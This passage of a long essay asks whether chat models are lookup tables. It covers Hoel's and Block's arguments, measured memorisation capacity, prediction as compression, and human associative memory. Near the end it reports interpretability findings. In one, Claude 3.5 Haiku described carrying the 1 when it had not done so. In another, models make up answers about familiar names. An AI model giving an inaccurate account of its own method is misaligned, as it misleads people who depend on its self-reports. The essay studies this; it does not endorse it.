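Other critics reject Hoel's assumptions about consciousness. In *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?*, jacktlab says the argument leaves out illusionists, who think there is nothing to explain beyond the mechanisms that make people report experiences, and dualists who think a non-physical mind measurably affects the brain. Hoel replies in the comments that both positions are extreme and neither helps language models. He says that if consciousness is an illusion, language models don't have it either, and he finds it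 very hard to see how a non-physical mind could affect a computer without breaking its code.

In a later post, *Why "A Disproof of LLM Consciousness" fails*, the same critic, jackmastermind, attacks the last step. The critic argues that we have no falsifiable, non-trivial theory of which physical systems are computing, yet nobody concludes that language models don't compute. This is the more serious objection because it applies even if every earlier step is correct. Hoel would then have shown only that science can't establish that a language model is conscious, not that it isn't.

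### Does learning make the difference?

Hoel thinks people can escape the argument because they learn all the time. He calls a system static if, randomness aside, the same input always produces the same output. A person who hears the same joke twice reacts differently the second time, so a static table can't stand in for a person in a test of learning. A theory based on learning isn't trivial either, since people can learn things that don't show in their behaviour until later.

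One could give the table the person's whole history along with each new input. Hoel objects that this changes what the system receives, so the table is no longer a fair substitute. But a chat model already receives its history as input. In the comments on The Intrinsic Perspective, a reply apparently by Hoel says a model learning from its prompt is "just in a different part of the lookup table".

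Block's machine makes this distinction hard to maintain. Its interrogator types one sentence at a time, and the machine keeps track of the conversation. It may answer "Why?" differently after a joke than after an insult, so it isn't static by Hoel's definition. Either keeping track of the conversation counts as learning, in which case a lookup table can learn, or it doesn't, in which case a machine that learns nothing can match an hour of a person's conversation, including the effects of whatever the person learns during that hour.

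Hoel partly anticipates this problem. He suggests that the relevant kind of learning might not involve a separate memory that the system reads and writes, and he doesn't claim to have ruled out every substitute for a learning system. But exempting humans from his argument then depends on a kind of learning he has yet to define.

It is also unclear what this implies for models that write to memory. If Zhao and Jones's model kept its memory between conversations, the same question could get different answers on different days, and the proof for static models wouldn't directly apply. Hoel treats continual learning as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, and says that adding a small learning module to a language model wouldn't necessarily make it conscious of its conversations.

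## Counting the entries: parameters, compression and table size

A lookup table that could replace a chat model would be vastly larger than the model. We can show this by counting the table's entries, without looking inside the model.

Take a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which is about the size that MemoryLLM and Engram use. Every additional token multiplies the number of possible contexts by 128,000:

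| Length of context | Possible contexts |
|---|---|
| 1 token | 128,000 |
| 2 tokens | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 3 tokens | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 20 tokens | 1.4 × 10¹⁰² |

Engram-27B has 26.7 billion parameters, which take up about 4.3 × 10¹¹ bits at 16 bits per parameter. A table with a single yes-or-no bit for every possible three-token context would need nearly 5,000 times as many bits.

No arrangement of the bits would let a model of this size store a separate, arbitrary reply for every three-token context. Two bits can be in four states, three bits in eight, and 4.3 × 10¹¹ bits in 2 to the power of 4.3 × 10¹¹. Each state is one possible model. But there are 2 to the power of 2.1 × 10¹⁵ ways to assign a yes or a no to every three-token context, so nearly all of these assignments match no possible model.

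### Smaller tables

The words "separate" and "arbitrary" both matter here. A program that always prints "Tell me more" can reply to every context of any length, yet it takes up only a few bytes. ELIZA needed only about two hundred lines to reply to anything. A table also shrinks if its contexts can share entries, as phrases share rows in Engram.

Most of the 10¹⁰² contexts are gibberish, so a table could leave them out. The ordinary transformer the same size as MemoryLLM had a perplexity of about 20 on web text, or roughly 20 likely choices per token. At that rate there are about 20²⁰, or 10²⁶, likely passages of 20 tokens, which is still far too many to store separately.

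A table of only the contexts that occurred in training would be much smaller. Engram-27B was trained on 262 billion tokens. At 17 bits per token, enough to identify each one in the vocabulary, the training text would take up 4.5 × 10¹² bits. That is only about ten times as many bits as the model contains, and ordinary text is repetitive enough to compress well. Counting contexts therefore doesn't rule out that a model is a compressed copy of its training text. To rule that out, we need to know how much a model can store.

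### Two bits or three and a half

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this with invented people. They chose each person's details at random, so they knew exactly how much information a model had to store:

| Detail | Possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Date of birth | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| City of birth | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
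| Subject of study | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| City of work | Follows from the employer | 0 |

This comes to 47.6 bits per person, plus a few for the name. The city of work adds nothing because a model can learn once where each employer is based and use that for everyone who works there.

Researchers turned personal details into short biographies and trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on them. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. At 2 bits per parameter, a million people would take up about 27 million parameters. When each fact appeared only 100 times, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

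Models without feed-forward layers also reached about 2 bits after 1,000 appearances. Attention layers can evidently store facts too, although causal tracing pointed mainly to feed-forward layers. But with 100 appearances, removing the feed-forward layers reduced capacity by more than a third.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on sequences of 64 tokens, each picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, and no rule predicts it from the others, so a model can only memorise the data. With larger datasets, the amount that a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits didn't store data.

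The two estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Allen-Zhu and Li count facts that a model has to recognise in many wordings, whereas Morris and colleagues count raw sequences. Both estimates also depend on how well the training works, so they are closer to lower bounds than to fixed constants. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, used Morris and colleagues' method on small two-layer transformers with random labels and got only 0.785 bits.

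A result in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to overturn these estimates. The researchers looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorise a given number of random facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object. The required width grew only logarithmically with the number of facts. A model with 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table could memorise 49,920 facts.

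But those facts contain about 700,000 bits, and 4,617 parameters can hold at most about 150,000 bits at 32 bits each. Most of the information must be in the embedding table, which has a row for every subject and makes up 99% of the model. With the embeddings included, Basareh and colleagues get 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for their six largest datasets, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

They also found that models need less room for facts that follow from other facts. In one dataset, every relation worked in both directions, as "sibling" does. In another, a third of the facts combined two others, as "grandmother" combines "mother" and "parent". From 360 facts upward, both datasets fitted into narrower models than the same number of unrelated facts. This advantage disappeared when the researchers tuned the training less thoroughly. A transformer can therefore store related facts more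 compactly, but ordinary training may not achieve this.

### Prediction as compression

Morris and colleagues measure memorisation by how much a model helps to compress a text. This works because any program that predicts text can also compress it, using arithmetic coding.

Suppose a model assigns "mat" a probability of 1/2 and "sofa" 1/4 as the next word after "The cat is on the". The compressor divides the numbers between 0 and 1 in the same proportions, so "mat" might get the range from 0 to 0.5 and "sofa" the range from 0.5 to 0.75. If the next word is "mat", the compressor keeps the range from 0 to 0.5 and divides it in proportion to the model's probabilities for the word after that. At the end of the text, it saves any number from the remaining range. Another program recovers the text by running the same model and checking at each step which word's range contains the saved number.

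Each halving of the range adds one bit to the number, so a token with a probability of 1/2 costs one bit and a token with a probability of 1/1,000 costs about ten. In general, the cost is

−log₂(probability of the token)

Training a language model lowers the average of this same quantity, so a better predictor is automatically a better compressor. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to 4.3 bits per token, compared with 17 bits for simply giving the token's number in the vocabulary. (The program that unpacks the text also needs the model, so the saving is real only if the text is long enough to make up for the model's size.)

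Morris and colleagues use this to separate memorising from generalising. If a passage takes 200 bits to encode with a model that knows English well but has never seen the passage, and 50 bits when the model under study is available too, the model under study has memorised 150 bits of it. The correct answer to "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" may take very few bits with either model, so the model under study is not counted as having memorised it, even if the question was in its training data.

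At 3.6 bits per parameter, Engram-27B could memorise just under 10¹¹ bits. One of Cheng and colleagues' smaller models needed about 2.5 bits per token for ordinary text, even with what it had learned about language in general. At that rate, the exact wording of 262 billion tokens would take up 6.5 × 10¹¹ bits, nearly seven times Engram-27B's capacity. In Morris and colleagues' more extreme example, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens could memorise about one bit for every 520 tokens. It may still reproduce famous passages, because a few passages can use a disproportionate share of its capacity.

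A large model can't keep a complete copy of its training text. Ted Chiang popularized this idea in a 2023 *New Yorker* essay, *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*. A JPEG file saves space by discarding some of a picture's detail, and the software that displays it fills in the gaps with plausible values. Chiang compared a chatbot's false statements to the flaws that this compression leaves in a picture.

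The comparison explains well why a model can get the gist of a page right and a date on it wrong. But compression can do more than make a copy worse, which the comparison may obscure. The network that learned to add modulo 113 replaced its memorised examples with a more economical method that also works for new sums. Chiang acknowledges in his essay that the best way to compress a long list of sums would be to work out the principles of arithmetic, and he took GPT-3's mistakes with large numbers as a sign that it had not done so.

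Morris and colleagues saw a similar change when they trained models on web text. With small datasets, the models memorised individual passages. Performance on new text began to improve only when the dataset exceeded the model's capacity. One explanation they mention is that a model without room for every passage has to share information between passages. With enough deduplicated text, the models completed passages from their training data no more often than passages they had never seen.

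Limited capacity can't be the only reason models generalise. Song and Ye trained transformers on division modulo a prime number, and some small models learned the general method at once, although they had more than enough capacity to memorise the examples. For these models, learning the method took less time than memorising random answers of the same total size. Larger models memorise faster, so they tended to memorise the examples first and find the method later.

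### From small size to intelligence

If a chat model is too small to be a list of replies, one might conclude that it must be doing something intelligent. Before chat models existed, many people used a version of this argument against John Searle, who imagined a man in a room answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word.

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, reports a reply to Searle. According to this reply, Searle's story encourages us to imagine something as simple as a giant table, which wouldn't understand anything. But a giant table couldn't fit into the observable universe. If we imagine a compact and efficient program instead, we have to explain how it works despite being so small, and the natural explanation is that it has abstract concepts and can learn and reason.

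The argument relies on the fact that a full table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, while a program's requirements might grow only polynomially, for instance with the square of the length. Aaronson notes the strange consequence that two programs could behave identically, and one would be conscious *because* it was efficient. He finds the reply to Searle very interesting but is reluctant to take a position on it.

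He concludes only that anyone who claims no computer could pass the Turing test must argue about the time or memory it would need. If people need to exchange at most 10²⁰ bits before they judge each other to be conscious, then a table of every such conversation is finite, and a computer could in principle use it to pass.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, tries to reconcile two attitudes to the test. Most philosophers think passing it doesn't prove intelligence, but a machine that passed would be very impressive. He proposes accepting strong statistical evidence instead of logical proof, and considering only machines that could exist.

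With 20 likely choices per token, there are about 10²⁶ likely passages of 20 tokens. If a machine stores replies to 10¹² of them and an interrogator picks a passage at random, the chance that the machine has an entry for it is 1 in 10¹⁴. If the machine gives sensible replies to several passages picked this way, we can be practically certain that it isn't relying on separate entries. A bigger machine could store enough entries only for short passages. Aaronson cites an upper limit of roughly 10¹²² bits for any process we could observe, and the number of likely passages exceeds that limit at 94 tokens, which is only a few sentences.

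So a small program that copes with so many inputs must exploit some structure in them. It needn't be intelligent to do this. The chain of adder tables exploits structure too, and nobody thinks it understands numbers. To show that the program is intelligent, the argument also needs the premise that the only compact way to hold a sensible conversation is to learn and reason. This may well be true, but we can't establish it from the program's size. Block's computer that works out the path of every particle in your body is a possible counterexample, because it needn't grow exponentially either.

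When a system has few possible inputs, its size is also a poor guide to whether it looks up answers or computes them. julianrdcosta estimates that a chip storing the products of all pairs of single digits needs about 3,000 transistors, while a circuit that computes them needs about 1,500. But a table for multiplying ten-digit numbers would need about 10²⁰ rows.

Šekrst and Skansi (2021), in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, describe a table as a way to save time by using more space. A child who multiplies 771 by 81 looks up a few products she knows by heart and works out the rest. If she had memorised all products of two-digit and three-digit numbers, she wouldn't have to solve the problem. They conclude that a giant table "computes" but doesn't "solve". This conclusion matches most people's intuition, but Šekrst and Skansi support it mainly by requiring a real solution to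 be elegant and efficient, which is close to assuming that size matters. They also cite Ian Parberry's objection that there is no possible world in which computation takes no resources, so a person in Searle's room could never search such a table fast enough to keep up a conversation.

### A table that someone has compressed

The universe happens to be too small for Block's table. In his view, somebody could build the table if there were more room, and it would still lack intelligence. The lack of room can show that the chatbots we meet aren't such tables, but it can't explain why a table would be unintelligent.

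Block can also deny that compression adds intelligence, as he does for the branching version of his machine. It would be hard to disagree with him if a programmer zipped the list and the machine unzipped it before each search.

However, a machine that has to unpack the whole table needs as much room as the table. To stay small, it has to produce the one entry it needs without producing the others, as the adder does. The adder can be described as a compressed table of sums, but it "unpacks" the row for two numbers by adding them column by column. The more a table is compressed, the more of the work is in the unpacking, and the harder it is to justify the word "merely". The important thing for Block is then how rich the unpacking process is, which a count of bits can't measure.

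In *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014), the philosopher and computer scientist Drew McDermott questions whether the table is clearly an alternative to an intelligent program. He asks where the table's entries would come from. He rules out a team of people who act out every conversation, since they would supply the intelligence themselves. But if cognitive science one day produces a working computer model of a mind, a program could automatically transform that model, step by step, into a table that gives the same replies faster. McDermott argues that the table would be an optimised version of the model, so anyone who credits the model with mental states should be willing to credit the table with them too.

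Block's footnote about the cosmic accident suggests he might answer that the table's history makes no difference, because the machine only searches during the conversation. If the transformation replaces every step of reasoning with a stored result, the reasoning took place while the program was filling in the table and doesn't take place again when someone types a question. McDermott could reply that each step of the transformation changes very little, and that Block would have to say which step removes the intelligence. But small changes can add up to a large one. Replacing one column at a time can turn the adder into a full table of sums, which no longer uses a carry.

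## How people retrieve: associative memory in human thought

Most adults know that 7 × 8 is 56 without working it out. As children they may have had to add up sevens, but practice has replaced the calculation with a stored answer, much as McDermott's program turns a model of a mind into a table. We generally still regard adults who recall the answer this way as able to think.

This suggests a parity argument, which judges machines by the standard we apply to people:

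1. People rely on memory addressed by content, in which part of an item, or something similar to it, is enough to retrieve the rest.
2. People think.
3. So relying on such a memory doesn't show that a system fails to think.

The parity argument is valid, but it only removes one reason to deny that transformers think, without giving any reason to believe that they do. Whales, similarly, show that an animal can live in the sea and be a mammal, but this doesn't make sharks mammals. The argument also does little to show that Block's table thinks, since the table only searches its list.

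The first premise is true of multiplication, at least much of the time. In *Multiple routes to solution of single-digit multiplication problems*, LeFevre, Bisanz and colleagues (1996) asked undergraduates how they had solved each problem, and the students reported direct recall on about 80% of trials. Otherwise they used rules (anything times 0 is 0), added repeatedly, ran through a series such as 5, 10, 15, or started from a product they knew. These reports may be inaccurate, but products also come to mind when people don't need them. In a task that Tronsky describes, people see two digits, such as 4 and 3, then say whether a third number matches either one. They are slower and make more mistakes when the third number is 12, the product of the two.

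Addition is more controversial. According to Metcalfe (2010), Canadian university students solve up to 40% of basic additions by a procedure, such as working out 5 + 3 as 5 + 1 + 1 + 1. In *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting*, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020) defend the view that adults may solve even the smallest sums by counting very fast. If so, some of what feels like recall is calculation. This doesn't undermine the parity argument, which requires only that people sometimes rely on recall.

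### From counting to remembering

*Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (Logan, 1988) describes adults shifting from calculation to recall in the laboratory. They judged whether equations such as A + 2 = C were true, which this one is because C comes two letters after A. People normally do this by counting through the alphabet, taking 400 to 500 milliseconds per step.

The participants practised 80 such equations, using letters from only one half of the alphabet. After 12 sessions they had seen each equation 72 times, and the size of the number hardly affected how long they took. When they got letters from the other half in a 13th session, each step again took them about 400 milliseconds. They had learned the answers to particular equations and had not become much better at counting.

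Logan explains this as a race. Every time someone attends to a problem, memory stores a separate trace of it and its solution. When the problem comes up again, all its traces compete with the calculation, and the first to finish supplies the answer. The more traces there are, the sooner the fastest of them tends to arrive. This predicts that the average time falls as a power function of practice. For true equations with the number 2, the fitted curve is

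time in milliseconds = 384 + 2,052 × N^(−0.317)

where N is the number of times the person has seen the equation. The time falls from about 2.4 seconds at first to 1.4 seconds on the 8th occasion and 0.9 seconds on the 72nd.

The curve fitted badly for equations with the number 5, where people abruptly improved after about 24 presentations. Several had deliberately memorised these equations because they were the hardest. Logan, who tried the task himself, remembered G + 5 = L by his own name, Gordon Logan. Rickard later found a more general problem in two similar experiments. People had switched completely to memory by about the 60th exposure, but a power function described their progress only within each method, calculation or recall, and not overall. So the evidence for a shift to memory is stronger than the evidence for Logan's race.

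Practised participants resembled small lookup tables, but unlike the tables in earlier sections, they could still count when they met an equation they hadn't learned. They could probably also use their memories in reverse. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) describe an experiment by Rabinowitz and Goldberg in which people who had practised a few equations such as D + 3 = G were also quick when tested on them in reverse. Language models that learned who directed an invented film could not recall that fact in reverse.

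In 1984, Robert Siegler and Jeff Shrager proposed a model of how children can combine recall and calculation. A child first tries to remember the answer to a sum. If an answer comes to mind and its link with the sum is strong enough, the child says it. Otherwise the child may try to remember again, and eventually counts, perhaps on their fingers. Working out a sum strengthens its link with the answer the child reaches, so the child gradually needs to count less.

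People use recall while they think. To multiply 78 by 7, you recall that 7 × 8 is 56, write down the 6, recall that 7 × 7 is 49 and add the 5 you carried. Without the recalled products, the calculation would be slower but no more thoughtful. An obvious objection is that people recall 7 × 8 *instead* of thinking, and Logan himself says that we perform automatic activities "with little thought and conscious awareness". The parity argument therefore works best for recall that forms part of a longer process.

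### Completing patterns and blending traces

Psychologists and physicists have proposed several mechanisms for associative memory. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) uses the example of a reference to a physics paper by Kramers and Wannier. A good memory should recover the whole reference from "& Wannier, (1941)", and an ideal one would recover it even from the misspelling "Vannier".

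A network of four neurons is enough to show how this works. Let +1 stand for an active neuron and −1 for an inactive one, and suppose that the network stores the pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1). The connection between two neurons is +1 if the pattern puts them in the same state and −1 if it doesn't. Now start the network from a damaged copy, (+1, +1, −1, +1). The fourth neuron multiplies each of the other states by its connection and adds up the results:

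(−1)(+1) + (−1)(+1) + (+1)(−1) = −3

The total is negative, so the neuron switches to −1. The same calculation leaves the other three neurons unchanged, so the network has completed the pattern without searching through a list.

The network stores more patterns by adding their connections together, but eventually the patterns interfere with one another. In Hopfield's simulations with 100 neurons, 5 patterns were almost always stable. With 15, about half came back with few or no errors, and the rest turned into something quite different. When he started a smaller network from random states, about 10% of the runs ended in a stable pattern that nobody had stored and that had no obvious meaning.

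Hopfield's network is designed to settle on one memory. In MINERVA 2, a model by the psychologist Douglas Hintzman, every memory contributes to the answer. *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model* (Hintzman, 1986) describes each experience as leaving its own trace, a list of features with values of −1, 0 or +1. A cue contacts all the traces at once. The model measures how similar each trace is to the cue, cubes the result, and uses it as that trace's weight in a sum of all the traces. Cubing suppresses weak matches, so a trace with a similarity of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.512, while one with a similarity of 0.2 gets 0.008.

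The sum, which Hintzman calls the echo, can be something that no trace contains. Suppose that someone has seen three members of a category, and that the category's name is an equally good cue for all of them:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trace | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Second trace | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Third trace | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Sum | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |

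Every feature of the sum is positive, as in the pattern (+1, +1, +1, +1). Each trace is a distorted copy of that pattern. People show the same effect. In a standard experiment, they learn to classify dot patterns that are distortions of a few prototypes, without seeing the prototypes themselves. Weeks later, they often classify the prototypes at least as well as the patterns they studied. Hintzman's model reproduces this result by storing only individual experiences, even though people seem to have formed an abstract idea of each category. If he is right, a system can have abstract knowledge without storing any of it in abstract form.

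Ororbia and Kelly (2023), in *A Neuro-mimetic Realization of the Common Model of Cognition via Hebbian Learning*, compare formulas for associative memory with softmax attention. Each returns a sum of stored patterns, weighted by their similarity to a cue. A simple Hopfield network uses the similarity itself, MINERVA 2 raises it to a power, and softmax uses an exponential. If two patterns have similarities of 0.8 and 0.2, the better match gets 4 times the weight of the other in the Hopfield network, 64 times in MINERVA 2 with a power of 3, and 1.8 times with softmax. Multiplying the similarities by 7 before applying softmax raises its ratio to 67.

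The formulas also differ in whether their totals can signal familiarity. In MINERVA 2, the total activation is high when many traces resemble the cue and close to zero when none does, and Hintzman uses it to explain how people recognise things as familiar. Softmax weights always add up to one, so a transformer would have to get this signal from something else, such as how evenly the weights are spread.

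### Keys in the hippocampus, values in the cortex

Hopfield's network and Hintzman's model both use the same pattern to find a memory and to represent its content. Transformers separate these roles into keys and values, and Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) argue in *Key-value memory in the brain* that the brain does too. In their theory, the hippocampus stores the keys, which have to be easy to tell apart, and the neocortex stores the values, which have to represent the content accurately.

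On one account, people forget mainly because they fail to find memories that still exist. When Shiffrin asked people to recall the list before the one they had just seen, their performance depended on the length of that earlier list, not the newer one, which suggests that the newer words had not pushed out the older ones. In another experiment, people learned where words belonged. As time passed, they recalled fewer locations, but they placed the ones they did recall as precisely as before.

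The evidence for keys in the hippocampus comes partly from animals. Rats shocked in one place freeze there the next day but not in a different place. A week later they freeze in both. Putting them back briefly in the original place restores the distinction, but not if their hippocampus is damaged. We would expect this if the memory were still there and the rats had lost the means to address it.

A third kind of evidence is the feeling of knowing. People who can't recall an answer can often predict whether they will recognise it, and people can say whether they know the answer to a trivia question faster than they can give it. Gershman and colleagues suggest that the question has matched a key but not yet retrieved the value. This is hard to explain with a model that has no separate keys, because the only way to check whether something is in its memory is to retrieve at least part of it.

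Gershman and colleagues also trained a small network on digits and then on clothes, much as Irie had done earlier. Its accuracy on digits fell from about 99% to 9%, and strengthening the keys from the digit stage restored it without retraining. They compare this to experiments that revive lost memories in animals by stimulating particular cells. But, as in the earlier experiment, the network itself has no access to the separate keys.

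Gershman and colleagues call these connections speculative, but they make at least one testable prediction. When rooms or routes overlap, the hippocampus learns to represent them as less alike than they are. If this happens because the keys change, it should be reversible, which nobody had tested as of March 2025.

### Similar equations, different mechanisms

*Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (2021) rewrites a model of the hippocampus so that its retrieval step becomes attention without the softmax. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) finds that attention closely matches another biologically plausible model, under conditions that GPT-2 meets. These formulas don't show that transformers remember as people do, because the results compare one model with another, and the brain may not work like either of them.

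The triviality objection also applies to brains. The key-value description fits every linear layer trained by gradient descent, so the fact that it fits two systems doesn't show that they work alike. Gershman and colleagues' theory of the brain is informative because it adds claims about where the keys are stored and what people can report.

The two systems also learn differently, as far as anyone knows. Transformers learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to calculate how every weight should change. Ororbia and Kelly say that researchers have not agreed on any equivalent in the brain. They also note that the transformer's inventors used "attention" to name a useful calculation and weren't proposing a model of human attention.

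Even similar mistakes can have different causes. In the N-back task, a person sees a series of items and has to say whether each one matches the item N steps earlier, which gets harder as N increases. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) examines an earlier explanation of why language models might also do worse as N increases, based on a transformer with a single attention layer and no residual stream. As N goes from 1 to 6, this small model's score for telling matches from other items falls from 2.67 to 2.15, because softmax lets other positions take weight away from the right one. The decline disappears in a model with two layers and a residual stream. All full-size language models have both, so if they get worse as N increases, the cause is probably different.

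### What people do besides recall

Anyone who thinks people are more than retrieval systems can point to the abilities that surround recall. Four seem especially relevant, and current models have something like each of them, though often in a different place.

One difference is in learning from a single event. A person can remember one dinner for decades, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed to see each fact hundreds of times to store it efficiently. Within its context, though, a transformer remembers single events better than people do. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) studied whether models, like people, remember the beginning of a list best. The transformer was unsuitable for this because its context preserves the input without decay, so it recognised every item perfectly. But it has no way to keep the event once the context is gone. Zhao and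 Jones's memory layers are an attempt to supply one, though they are prone to forgetting.

People can also search their memory deliberately. If you can't remember a name, you might think of where you met the person. Gershman and colleagues cite evidence that new cues and repeated attempts bring back memories that seemed lost. A transformer can't try again while it is processing a token, because it has a fixed number of layers. It can try again in the text it generates, where each sentence becomes a cue for the next. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that R1-Zero, a model it had trained by rewarding correct answers, began to go back over its earlier steps and try other approaches without having been given examples of how to do this.

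Checking what comes to mind is harder to compare with what a transformer does, but in 2025 Lindsey and colleagues found something in Claude 3.5 Haiku that resembles the feeling of knowing. Features that lead the model to reply that it can't answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. If the name is familiar but the model hasn't learned the fact, it may make up an answer. People can make a milder version of this error. When the words of a question are made more familiar, people feel more strongly that they know the answer, but they are no better at recalling it.

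The last ability is falling back on calculation, as the children in Siegler's studies did when they counted and the adults in Logan's did with unfamiliar letters. A model can't switch to a longer method before it produces the next token, but it can write out the steps over several tokens, or send the sum to a calculator if the chat program provides one.

A model's description of its method is a poor guide to whether it retrieved or calculated an answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in school, although it had not done so. If Thevenot and Barrouillet are right, many adults make the opposite mistake and say they remembered an answer when they had counted.
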